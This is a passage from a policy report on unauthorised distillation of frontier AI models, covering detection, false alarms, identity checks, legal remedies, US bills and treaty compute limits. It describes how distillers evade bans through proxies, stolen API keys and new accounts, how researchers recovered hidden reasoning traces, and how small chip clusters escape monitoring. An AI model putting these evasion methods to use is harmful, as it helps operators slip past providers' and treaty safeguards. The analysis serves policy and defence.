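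Detection also takes time, and the distiller keeps whatever it collected in the meantime. OpenAI stopped the July campaign within days of its surge, but at Alibaba's peak rate a distiller could collect 1.2 million exchanges in under ten hours.

In November 2026, OpenAI said that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer, according to OKDIARIO. The increase could mean that more people are distilling, that OpenAI has become better at finding them, or that the same operators keep returning with new accounts. The number of accounts also doesn't measure how much they collect before OpenAI stops them. If 10,000 accounts each sent six requests a day for a week before OpenAI closed them, they would gather 420,000 exchanges, and three such weeks would produce more than 1.2 million.

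Published totals have a related weakness, because they can include legitimate traffic that the provider mistook for distillation and they omit any distillation it failed to recognise. Toner was careful to describe the 16 million exchanges as interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts.

### False alarms

A detector that is usually right about each account can still flag far more honest users than distillers, as in the earlier example of altered answers. The general formula is

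share of flags that are correct = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

where b is the share of accounts that distil, d is the share of distillers that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. When distillers are rare, f matters most. The table keeps that example's other assumptions: one account in a thousand distils, and the detector catches 90% of distillers.

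| False alarms among honest accounts | Distillers flagged, per million accounts | Honest accounts flagged, per million accounts | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A provider that banned every flagged account at the 1% rate would lose 11 honest customers for every distiller it banned. It could have people review the flags first, but an analyst who checked 20 accounts a day would need 545 days of work to review the accounts in the first row.

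Grouping accounts also helps here. In a cluster where one account in ten distils, 91% of the accounts flagged by the detector from the first row would actually be distilling. But the provider has to find the cluster first, and it may include honest customers of the same reseller.

Honest users are most likely to trigger a detector when their work resembles distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation from closed APIs as standard practice in the industry and a long-standing grey area. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, for instance, learned from a mix of open and closed models. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to raise awareness of unauthorised distillation without discouraging the authorised kind. A university that generates thousands of worked solutions to test a new training method will look much like a competitor gathering data, and in an outer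 member state it might also be one.

A joint project could also apply detection to whole countries. If five of its 100 outer members were distilling, a detector with the same accuracy would on average flag 4.5 of them and about one innocent country. About one accusation in six would be wrong, and wrongly accusing an ally of breaking an agreement is a serious matter. The assumed accuracy is also likely too high, because each country's distillation would be mixed with the traffic of millions of honest users.

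### Identity checks

Identity checks make it harder to replace banned accounts. Anthropic requires users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of access from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and bans those who fail. In February it said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users a check, but it lets a distiller use the model until the account is flagged.

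An identity check can also pass the wrong person. The proxy services that Anthropic describes use false identities and stolen payment cards. They also use login details and API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the account holder is genuine but the user is not. In a separate hacking case in the same report, criminals used one company's stolen AI key for about three weeks.

A ban can achieve little against a persistent operator, as Anthropic found with a platform that sold Claude to biologists in unsupported countries. In May 2026, it banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

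A member state wouldn't need false identities to collect a model's answers. If 10,000 civil servants registered with their real passports and each sent 20 requests a day, they would collect 1.2 million exchanges in six days. Identity checks would correctly confirm who they were, but the problem is what their government does with the answers.

Identity checks would still help a joint project keep non-members out and count each request against the right country's quota. But they would also give the host a record of what each foreign official had asked its model, which some members might find harder to accept than the quota.

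### Cloud providers and resellers

Many customers reach a model through another company, such as a cloud platform or an aggregator that offers many developers' models through a single connection. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, distillers use both, and some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. The model's owner may then see one large, respectable customer and be unable to identify the thousands of people using the model through it.

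These intermediaries could have a duty to verify their customers, attach a stable code to each end user's requests, and cut off a user when the model's owner finds a problem. The code would let the owner apply caps and look for coordinated activity across services, and it needn't reveal the user's name. OpenAI worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts in the July campaign. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's next step is to make sure models hosted by partners have the same protections as its own products.

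Detection is harder when customers use services that don't retain the content of their requests, though some, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to want that privacy. The biology platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking, and Anthropic says they continued to reach its models this way after the bans. A host could compromise by deleting the text of each request but keeping its time, length and user code. It could then still notice unusual volumes and coordinated timing, but not repeated prompts or attempts to extract reasoning.

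A clinic that wants help with patient letters usually buys software from a company that queries the model on its behalf, and to the host that company looks much like a reseller. If a joint project tried to prevent resale by forbidding all such intermediaries, most of the member's population would lose access to the model. Licensing the intermediaries is more practical, although the member's government may own some of the licensed companies or have legal power over them.

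### Sharing information between developers

Distillers spread their requests across several developers' models, so each developer sees only part of a campaign. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the Forum and government channels.

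Sharing is useful partly because distillers look for the easiest target. Anthropic says that after Zhipu's staff gave up on Claude Fable, they switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Different developers' models can also have the same flaw. Independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models by giving the encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the three companies acknowledged their report.

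Cooperation between competing developers raises an antitrust question, because courts can treat an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott. Warnings about suspicious addresses or prompts are easier to defend, since they resemble the threat information that banks and software companies already exchange. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But distillation may not count as a cyber threat, since a distiller may pay for every answer without breaking into any system. It may also compete with every company that receives the warning. If three leading developers all cut off a small maker of open models because of a shared list, the small company would have good reason to complain.

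The developers can reduce this risk by sharing technical indicators but not prices or customers' sales figures, and by deciding separately whom to ban. Deciding separately also guards against mistakes, since each company has to check the evidence in its own records.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the industry's defences necessary but insufficient and argues for targeted government help. A joint project with a monopoly on frontier models would have less need to share information, because it would see all the traffic. It would also have to be more careful about bans, since a user it wrongly cut off couldn't go to a competitor.

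### Logs of genuine conversations

Rate limits, identity checks and detection apply to the person who sends a request. They do not restrict someone who obtains the conversation afterwards, such as a buyer of chat logs. The users in those logs ask varied questions under their real identities, and each may stay well within the limits.

There is already a market for such logs. Anthropic says some proxy services save their users' exchanges without telling them and sell the transcripts to AI developers. Ordinary applications and routing services can do the same, and the transcripts SenseTime bought came from intermediaries of this kind.

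Xiaomi's case was somewhat easier to detect than the purchase of finished Claude transcripts, which doesn't require the buyer to contact Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period partly to gather conversations from programmers around the world. But Xiaomi then had to send those conversations to Claude to get Claude's answers, and it did so through more than 1,500 accounts, creating activity that Anthropic could detect.

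An outer member state could collect far more logs without buying any. If 50,000 civil servants each sent 20 requests on each of 250 working days, they would produce 250 million exchanges a year, more than the 151 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months. Most would be routine letters and summaries of little value for training. If one in a hundred was worth keeping, the state would still have 2.5 million examples, about twice as many as Guha and colleagues' largest dataset.

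The host could require members to delete the model's answers after use, but that would conflict with ordinary record-keeping. A hospital must be able to show what advice a doctor relied on, and a ministry may have to explain a decision in court years later. Both need to keep each question with its answer, and a distiller needs the same pairs for fine-tuning.

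## Contract terms, intellectual property law and state measures

Customers may usually keep a model's answers, but how they may use them later depends mainly on the provider's terms of service. Copyright, trade secret and computer-misuse laws might strengthen those terms, but each was written for a different kind of taking and fits distillation poorly. In 2026 American politicians proposed punishing distillers directly, but their main bill had apparently not become law by early December.

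### What the terms forbid

The leading American developers all forbid customers from using their models to build rivals. They revise their terms often. The table summarises the 2025 versions for business customers and programmers.

| Developer | What the terms forbid | Exceptions and additions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products | Customers may train classifiers for their own use and fine-tune OpenAI's own models |
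| Anthropic | Using the service to build a competing product, including by training competing models | Anthropic may approve exceptions, and customers may not help others break the rule |
| Google (Gemini API) | Using the service to develop models that compete with it | Customers may not try to extract or replicate the underlying models |

All three bans depend on the word "compete", which is hard to apply to a product that has so many uses. A hospital that trains a small model to summarise discharge letters has replaced a service it could have bought from OpenAI, but few people would call the hospital a competitor. An output tier would need a clearer rule, such as a ban on training any general-purpose model.

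Developers of open-weight models allow more distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and expressly allowed others to distil it. Meta's early Llama licences banned using outputs to improve other language models. Meta allowed this from Llama 3.1 in 2024, but required anyone who distributed the resulting model to begin its name with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 3 treat a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma as a derivative, so Google's restrictions on harmful use also apply to the student model. A joint project could take the same approach, accepting that members will train student models and trying to govern how they use them.

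### Whom a contract binds

To win a claim for breach of contract, a developer must show that the distiller accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Someone who opens an account and clicks "agree" has normally accepted the terms, but a company that buys saved conversations may not have.

Suppose a programmer uses Claude through a routing service. The service saves the conversations and sells them to a data vendor, which resells them to an AI company. The routing service has probably broken its agreement with Anthropic, but the vendor and the AI company have no agreement with Anthropic. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced the licence inside a box of software against the buyer, but observed that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy on the street.

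A developer could claim that the buyer induced the breach. The developer would have to prove that the buyer knew about the terms and deliberately caused someone to break them. The claim might succeed against a company that commissions a dataset from a reseller, but would be unlikely to succeed against one that buys a dataset already on the market.

Damages are also hard to quantify. Unless the distiller used stolen cards, the developer was paid for the answers, so its loss is the business it later loses to the student model. To quantify that loss, the developer would have to show how much of the student's success came from the distilled data, which outside researchers haven't managed to do for any Chinese model.

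American courts also disagree about how far a contract can restrict copying that copyright law allows. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed an early version of a claim by X, the social media company, against a firm that had collected its users' public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright in material it didn't own. A distiller could make the same argument against a developer that claims control over its model's answers.

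The closest precedent is a dispute over ordinary software. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of the SAS Institute's statistical program under a licence that limited their use, studied how the program behaved and wrote a rival that could run the same scripts. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and that a licence can't stop a lawful user from studying how it works. An American appeals court nevertheless upheld a $79 million judgment against World Programming for breach of contract and fraud, a sum that included tripled damages. In 2018 the English High Court refused to enforce the American judgment.

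A European court might not extend that protection to a distiller, since an API customer never has a copy of the program. But the case shows that the same conduct can be lawful in one country and lead to a large judgment in another, even when the countries are allies. An American developer would be less likely to collect from a company in China, where courts rarely enforce American judgments.

### Copyright in machine-written text

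Copyright binds everyone, including a buyer who signed no contract with the developer. To rely on it, the developer would have to prove that it owns the copyright in the model's answers and that the distiller copied protected expression from them.

A developer's copyright claim against a distiller would probably fail because the developer doesn't own the model's answers. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the US Copyright Office said that year that a prompt alone generally doesn't make the user an author. Most chatbot answers would therefore belong to nobody. If an answer did qualify for copyright, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms transfer whatever rights they have in it to the customer. Some other countries protect AI-generated work more readily, but that needn't help the developer. In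 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture and gave it to the user who had written the prompts. By that reasoning, a Chinese distiller would own the text it collected.

Copyright also does not protect ideas or methods. A student model that learns from a worked solution how to break up a problem has taken a method, but its developer copied the solution's text to train it. A company that sued over this copying would have to overcome a fair use defence, which the American companies themselves rely on when authors sue them.

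### Trade secrets and hidden reasoning

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To win a claim, the owner must show that someone obtained, used or disclosed it improperly. Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it.

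A model's weights easily qualify as trade secrets, but its ordinary answers don't, since the developer sends them to anyone who pays. The developer could argue that millions of answers together reveal something no single answer does. An appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes one at a time, and a rival used a bot to take millions of them. The court held that the public availability of each quote didn't settle whether taking so many was improper.

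Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, whereas a distiller's prompts make the model write new text, so there was no stored collection of answers to keep secret. The trade secret argument is stronger for hidden reasoning traces, which the developer encrypts and withholds from every customer. A company that used false identities to extract them would have obtained protected information by misrepresentation. Encrypting and withholding traces therefore strengthens the developer's legal position as well as making distillation harder, and a host that shows its members full traces gives up much of its claim to secrecy.

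### Fraudulent accounts and computer misuse

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, to obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access. He had broken his department's rules, but he was entitled to look up that information. Most distillers have a working account, and a customer who may query a model but trains on the answers seems to be in the same position as the officer.

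False accounts make the case stronger, to different degrees.

| How the distiller gets access | Strength of a computer-misuse claim |
|---|---|
| An account in its own name | Weak, since breaking the terms probably isn't enough |
| An account with a false name or location | Uncertain, since the provider did grant access, but to someone it would have refused |
| A new account after the provider has banned it | Fairly strong, since a court in 2016 held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after a ban |
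| Another company's stolen API key | Strong |

Prosecutors could also charge a distiller with wire fraud if it used false identities or stolen cards to obtain a paid service. These laws cover how the distiller gained access to the model, but not its use of the outputs for training. They therefore offer no remedy against a member state whose civil servants query the model under their own names.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a firm that collected data from public profiles, shows that a contract claim can succeed where a claim under the hacking law looks weak. In 2022 an appeals court thought that collecting public data probably didn't violate the hacking law. Later that year a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors' fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000. A contract claim also looks the most promising of the four routes against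 a distiller with its own account.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have sued anyone for distilling a frontier model, and no court appears to have ruled on whether this is unlawful. Developers may have decided that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. They would have to disclose logs and detection methods to the defendant, answer questions about their own training data, and then try to collect damages from a company on another continent.

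### What the US government did in 2026

A government can punish a foreign company without winning any of these arguments in court. On 23 April the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo committed the administration to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

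To settle whether antitrust law permits sharing warnings, Just Security proposes that the antitrust agencies approve narrow exchanges of security information and that Congress then pass an exemption, as it did for sharing cyber threat information in 2015.

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced on 15 April. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish the distillers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which requires American exporters to get a licence before supplying the companies on it. The president could also choose to freeze offenders'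 assets in the United States. Just Security favours this discretion because a president could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stops distilling.

The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill as a way to close the loophole that distillation opens in chip controls. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the bill would give the United States more time to develop AI safely.

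The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid such use. Extraction that violates such terms would therefore count even if the user gave their real name. By rewriting its terms of service, a developer could widen the range of conduct that the government may punish.

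| Conduct | Would the bill, as introduced, apply? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company queries Claude through false accounts to train a model | Yes |
| A British university trains a small model on GPT's answers in its own name, against the terms | Yes, because a foreign distiller counts as an "entity of concern" whatever its country |
| An American start-up does the same | It fits the definition, but the bill penalises only foreign distillers |
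| A Chinese company trains on the outputs of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released openly | No, because the model isn't closed |
| A Chinese company buys conversations that others had with Claude | Unclear, because the definition refers to querying and the buyer sends no queries |

The government could infer the purpose of queries from their volume, timing and coordination, their focus on particular skills, and whether they coincide with the development of another model. Developers look for much the same signs and run the same risk of false alarms. A false alarm from the government would have worse consequences, because the bill sets out no way to contest being placed on the public list.

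Read literally, the bill's Entity List provision requires a vote only on companies identified for conduct after the initial assessment. That assessment may take 180 days, and the vote is due 210 days after enactment, so the provision might cover only distillation within a 30-day period. It would not cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, though the president could still freeze the assets of the companies behind them. The restriction is probably a drafting mistake, and the committee amended the bill before approving it.

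The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's tracking page for the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which shows that the full House and Senate had yet to approve it. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Hansen was still calling for its passage in mid-November. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three bills for inclusion, all about chips and chipmaking machines, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Bills that don't pass lapse at the end of a Congress, and the next one convenes on 3 January 2027 under Democratic control, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version could win support from both parties.

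A bipartisan bill introduced on 22 October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill went to the House science committee and sets no deadline for finishing the standards. The House's China committee sought harsher measures. In April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, it proposed treating distillation as industrial espionage, referring cases to the Justice Department and considering DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. It repeated its general demand for penalties in a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

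The executive branch could have listed these companies at any time during the year without a new law. As of mid-October it had listed none of them for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List in late November. The accusations against Megaspeed, however, concerned chips.

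A listing may do little to deter distillation. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 because of alleged links to China's military, and Anthropic still attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. An unlisted company has more to lose, since a listed one has already lost its easy access to American chips. Freezing assets would be more severe, but Just Security warns that it could disrupt payments and hosting and raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

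The government's most forceful measure targeted chips. On 15 November the Commerce Department's export control bureau published a rule on remote access to advanced chips, to stop companies from avoiding export controls by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people saying that Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, and that the chip rule could delay it into 2027. If they are right, technical safeguards had helped delay the model before Congress passed any penalty for distillation.

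### China's threatened countermeasures

China hasn't specified the countermeasures it threatened in September. One option is its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which allows the government to freeze foreigners' assets in China and lets Chinese companies sue firms that carry out foreign sanctions against them. An American cloud company with business in China could then face penalties in the United States for serving Moonshot and a lawsuit in China for refusing.

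Beijing could also withhold Chinese models. The House committees say it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A restriction on new releases would hurt these companies, though they could keep the weights they already have.

### Who is entitled to complain

In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that it is far from clear who owns the data inside AI systems. Many authors, musicians and publishers say that American developers built their models from work they had no permission to use. To these critics, a developer that now objects to training on its outputs is asking for a protection it denied to others. Sony Music Publishing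 and Warner Chappell are suing Anthropic over tens of thousands of songs (*Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement*, Business Standard), and the owners of 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded want nearly $50 million from the company (*Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*, Law360). WikiHow is suing OpenAI over more than 11,000 instructional articles, and the makers of Grok face three suits over books (*Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*, Law360).

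Developers answer that distillers lie about who they are. This distinguishes distillation from collecting public web pages, but less clearly from downloading pirated books, as Anthropic did. In the lawsuit over those books, the judge separated how a company acquires a work from whether it may train on it, and held that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use. Under the same distinction, a distiller would be at fault for using false accounts or stolen cards, but one that obtained its text honestly would have a good defence.

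Developers also say that their models matter to national security. This gives governments a reason to restrict distillation regardless of what the developers did in the past, just as a government may restrict exports of a machine whose maker infringed a patent. It doesn't show that a developer owns its model's answers, and it has little bearing on the British university in the table.

Their remaining argument is that a student model lacks its teacher's safeguards. This is true, and it matters most when the distiller publishes the weights, since the House committees estimate that removing a published model's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of compute. But users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models that American companies publish. The danger comes from releasing a capable model without lasting safeguards, and distillation is one of several ways to produce one.

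In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' editorial summaries, largely because Ross meant to compete with Thomson Reuters. Developers could make the same argument against distillers, but doing so would strengthen the case against themselves, since the music publishers argue that Claude's lyrics compete with songs by human writers. Developers have a good complaint about fraudulent access, but their complaint about the training itself is much weaker.

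### Bans on building rivals

The terms of service could also limit competition, even when everyone is honest. AI models are becoming a normal tool for writing software and doing research, and a ban on using them to build competing models is like a machine-tool maker forbidding its customers to make machine tools. A start-up might have to compete with the companies that sell the best models without using those models itself.

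The developers can reply that training a student model takes advantage of work they paid for, and that they would invest less if anyone could copy the results cheaply. American law rarely requires a company to help its competitors. European law is stricter, but mainly with companies that dominate a market, and several developers currently compete to build the most capable models.

Competition among the developers of leading closed models doesn't help start-ups much if those developers all impose the same ban. A start-up can't switch to a leading closed model with more generous terms, so it turns to open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the bans may add to the dependence on Chinese models that worries the House committees.

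Similar terms don't prove that the companies agreed on them, but leading developers are already being sued over another alleged agreement. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the suit accuses the four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

A joint project with a monopoly would have no competitors to point to. Its founders could exempt it from their competition laws, since preventing rivals is part of its purpose. Outer members would depend on a single supplier that had forbidden them to develop an alternative, so they would have reason to ask for guaranteed prices and continued access before accepting the ban.

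## Undertakings by states in a joint project and how to verify them

A joint project that grants access by treaty knows which government its users answer to, whereas Anthropic has to work out who is behind a suspicious account. The project can make each government's access depend on that government's conduct and require it to admit inspectors. It can also hold the government responsible for companies and universities on its territory, so a developer that buys transcripts without signing any contract still puts its country's access at risk.

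These powers are useful only if the project asks states for the right promise and can tell whether they are keeping it. Inspectors would find it very hard to check the obvious promise, which is not to distil.

### What two draft treaties require

Forethought's draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Members may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only if the project approves and can check that they aren't making the model capable of automating AI research to a meaningful degree. A non-member stays in good standing if it has "verifiably" not tried to exceed the limit without permission and has not committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The draft doesn't explain how a non-member would prove this.

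Deciding whether a country is in good standing takes two-thirds of the votes, which are allocated by shareholding. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them, so the United States could block any suspension. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, just enough to impose one. An outer member caught distilling might keep its access simply because it was a useful American ally.

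The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, has drafted a very different treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable while letting countries use existing models. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Below these limits, any run above 10²² FLOP needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval or oversight.

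Neither draft mentions distillation. Under Forethought's draft, an outer member could train a student model on the project's answers and stay in good standing, provided the training took less than 10²⁷ FLOP. The MIRI draft comes closer, because for runs above 10²² FLOP the developer must give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft counts "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, so the coalition could refuse to approve training on a particular model's outputs. The MIRI draft also obliges each state to enforce the limits on everyone in its jurisdiction. Forethought's test is only whether countries have "themselves" tried to train such models, so the position of private companies is unclear.

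### Three promises a state could make

A treaty could deal with distillation directly, by banning it, or indirectly, through rules about training in general.

| Undertaking | What inspectors have to establish | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train on the project's outputs | Where the data came from in every training run, however small | Reworded answers, and grades or tasks that the project's model supplied |
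| Not to train frontier models | Whether any large group of chips has trained a model above the limit | A student that is highly capable despite little training |
| To report training above a compute threshold | Whether the state has left out any large run | Every run below the threshold |

A ban on training with the project's outputs is hard to verify because the forbidden material is ordinary text. Hospitals and ministries have good reasons to keep the model's answers, so finding an archive of them doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors would have to show that someone used the archive for training, and the training run might have lasted only an afternoon. The ban would also have to cover the scores that the project's model gives as a judge during reinforcement learning, which look like any other numbers.

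Such a ban would also prohibit much harmless work. Toner told the Senate that academics often distil major companies' models in their research, and that most people consider this legitimate if the academics aren't building a commercial rival. A treaty could exempt research, but inspectors would then have to judge each student model's purpose as well as how its developers trained it.

A ban on training frontier models is easier to check than a ban on training with outputs, because frontier training needs large numbers of chips, which take up space and draw a lot of power. If a state keeps to the first ban, the second adds fairly little. The state could still fine-tune an existing model on the project's answers and might end up with a good copy of the project's model. But improving the copy much further would take a great deal of reinforcement learning, and building a successor would take pre-training.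 Both require enough chips that inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The ban on frontier training is much less adequate if the project also wants to control what the copy can do.

A duty to report large training runs is the least demanding undertaking for states. Belfield suggests that governments start by making companies announce frontier runs in advance, then add risk assessments, usage reports from data centres and eventually inspections. He would let only participants accumulate the newest chips. An outer member with its own AI industry might accept a reporting duty more readily than a ban. Reporting would give the host early warning of a rival but wouldn't stop anyone from distilling.

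### Why distillation fits under a compute limit

Both the ban on frontier training and the reporting duty need a definition of a large run. Ideally the limit would apply to a model's capabilities, but developers only learn those after training, so treaties use compute instead. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Each token takes about two operations per weight to pass through the network, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts only those.

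The formula gives small numbers for distillation because a student model trains on far fewer tokens than a model in pre-training. The last column below uses the MIRI draft's assumptions about how fast 16 Nvidia H100 chips run. A cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is the largest the draft leaves unmonitored.

| Student | Training text | Compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
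| 32 billion weights | 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens, used five times | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 minutes |
| 32 billion weights | 1.2 million examples of 10,000 tokens | 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Under 2 days |
| 400 billion weights | 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP | 8 weeks |
| 400 billion weights | 16 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months |

(These times are optimistic. Training the s1 student, which resembles the first row, took 26 minutes. The larger student would also need several times as much memory as 16 chips have, unless its developers updated only a small part of its weights.)

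Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 2,600 times the largest figure in the table. A state fine-tuning the larger student on exchanges of 10,000 tokens would need about 42 billion of them to reach the limit, over 200 times as many as Anthropic reported in September 2026. A limit designed for pre-training therefore has practically no effect on distillation.

The MIRI limits do better. A state could train the smaller student without telling anyone, but it would need approval to train the larger student on short exchanges and couldn't legally train it on the long ones. The draft's separate limit for existing models matters because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them are free to download. A treaty that counted only new pre-training would let a state start from one of these models.

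Reinforcement learning is easier to detect than fine-tuning. If the larger student generated 100 billion tokens of attempts and trained on all of them, each token would take about two operations per weight to generate and about six to train on. The total would be 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over three times the MIRI limit for existing models but still a tiny fraction of Forethought's limit.

A treaty could also count the compute the teacher used to generate the training data. Generating 32 billion tokens with a trillion-weight teacher would add 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, nearly doubling the third row's total. But inspectors would be trying to find out whether the student had a teacher, and they could only add this compute if they already knew that it did.

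Low limits also burden ordinary companies. MIRI's limit for new models is below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, and training a model at that limit costs only around a million dollars, so many companies would need permission for their work. Even a low limit gets weaker over time. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year, and recent data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, a training run at the limit could achieve after three years what takes 27 times as much compute today. Distillation is one example of how this happens, since better data can make a model more capable without extra training compute.

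### Watching the chips

Scher and colleagues would require states to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Inspectors there would use cameras, power readings and network measurements to check what the chips were doing. Chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so inspectors could also install network cables too slow for training.

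This works best on large clusters. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find 10,000 chips in one place, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hundred H100s could do the larger student's shorter training run in about nine days, so the clusters most useful to a secret distiller are among the hardest to find. The draft also estimates that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

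An operator might also connect several small clusters over the internet and train a model across them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses this threat. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers lists one that examines how far distributed training undermines compute controls and suggests countermeasures. A distiller often wouldn't need to connect clusters, because one small cluster is enough.

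Slow connections between chips may also hinder reinforcement learning less than they hinder ordinary training. Much of the running time in reinforcement learning is spent generating attempts, which looks much like normal use of a model. A state could generate the attempts on monitored chips with slow connections, then move the text to a hidden cluster to update the weights. The hidden cluster would still have to do much of the arithmetic.

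Outer members are easier to monitor because the project's model runs on the host's servers, so a member that relies on it has less need for large clusters of its own. The host could offer members more access in return for keeping few chips, although that would make them even more dependent on the host.

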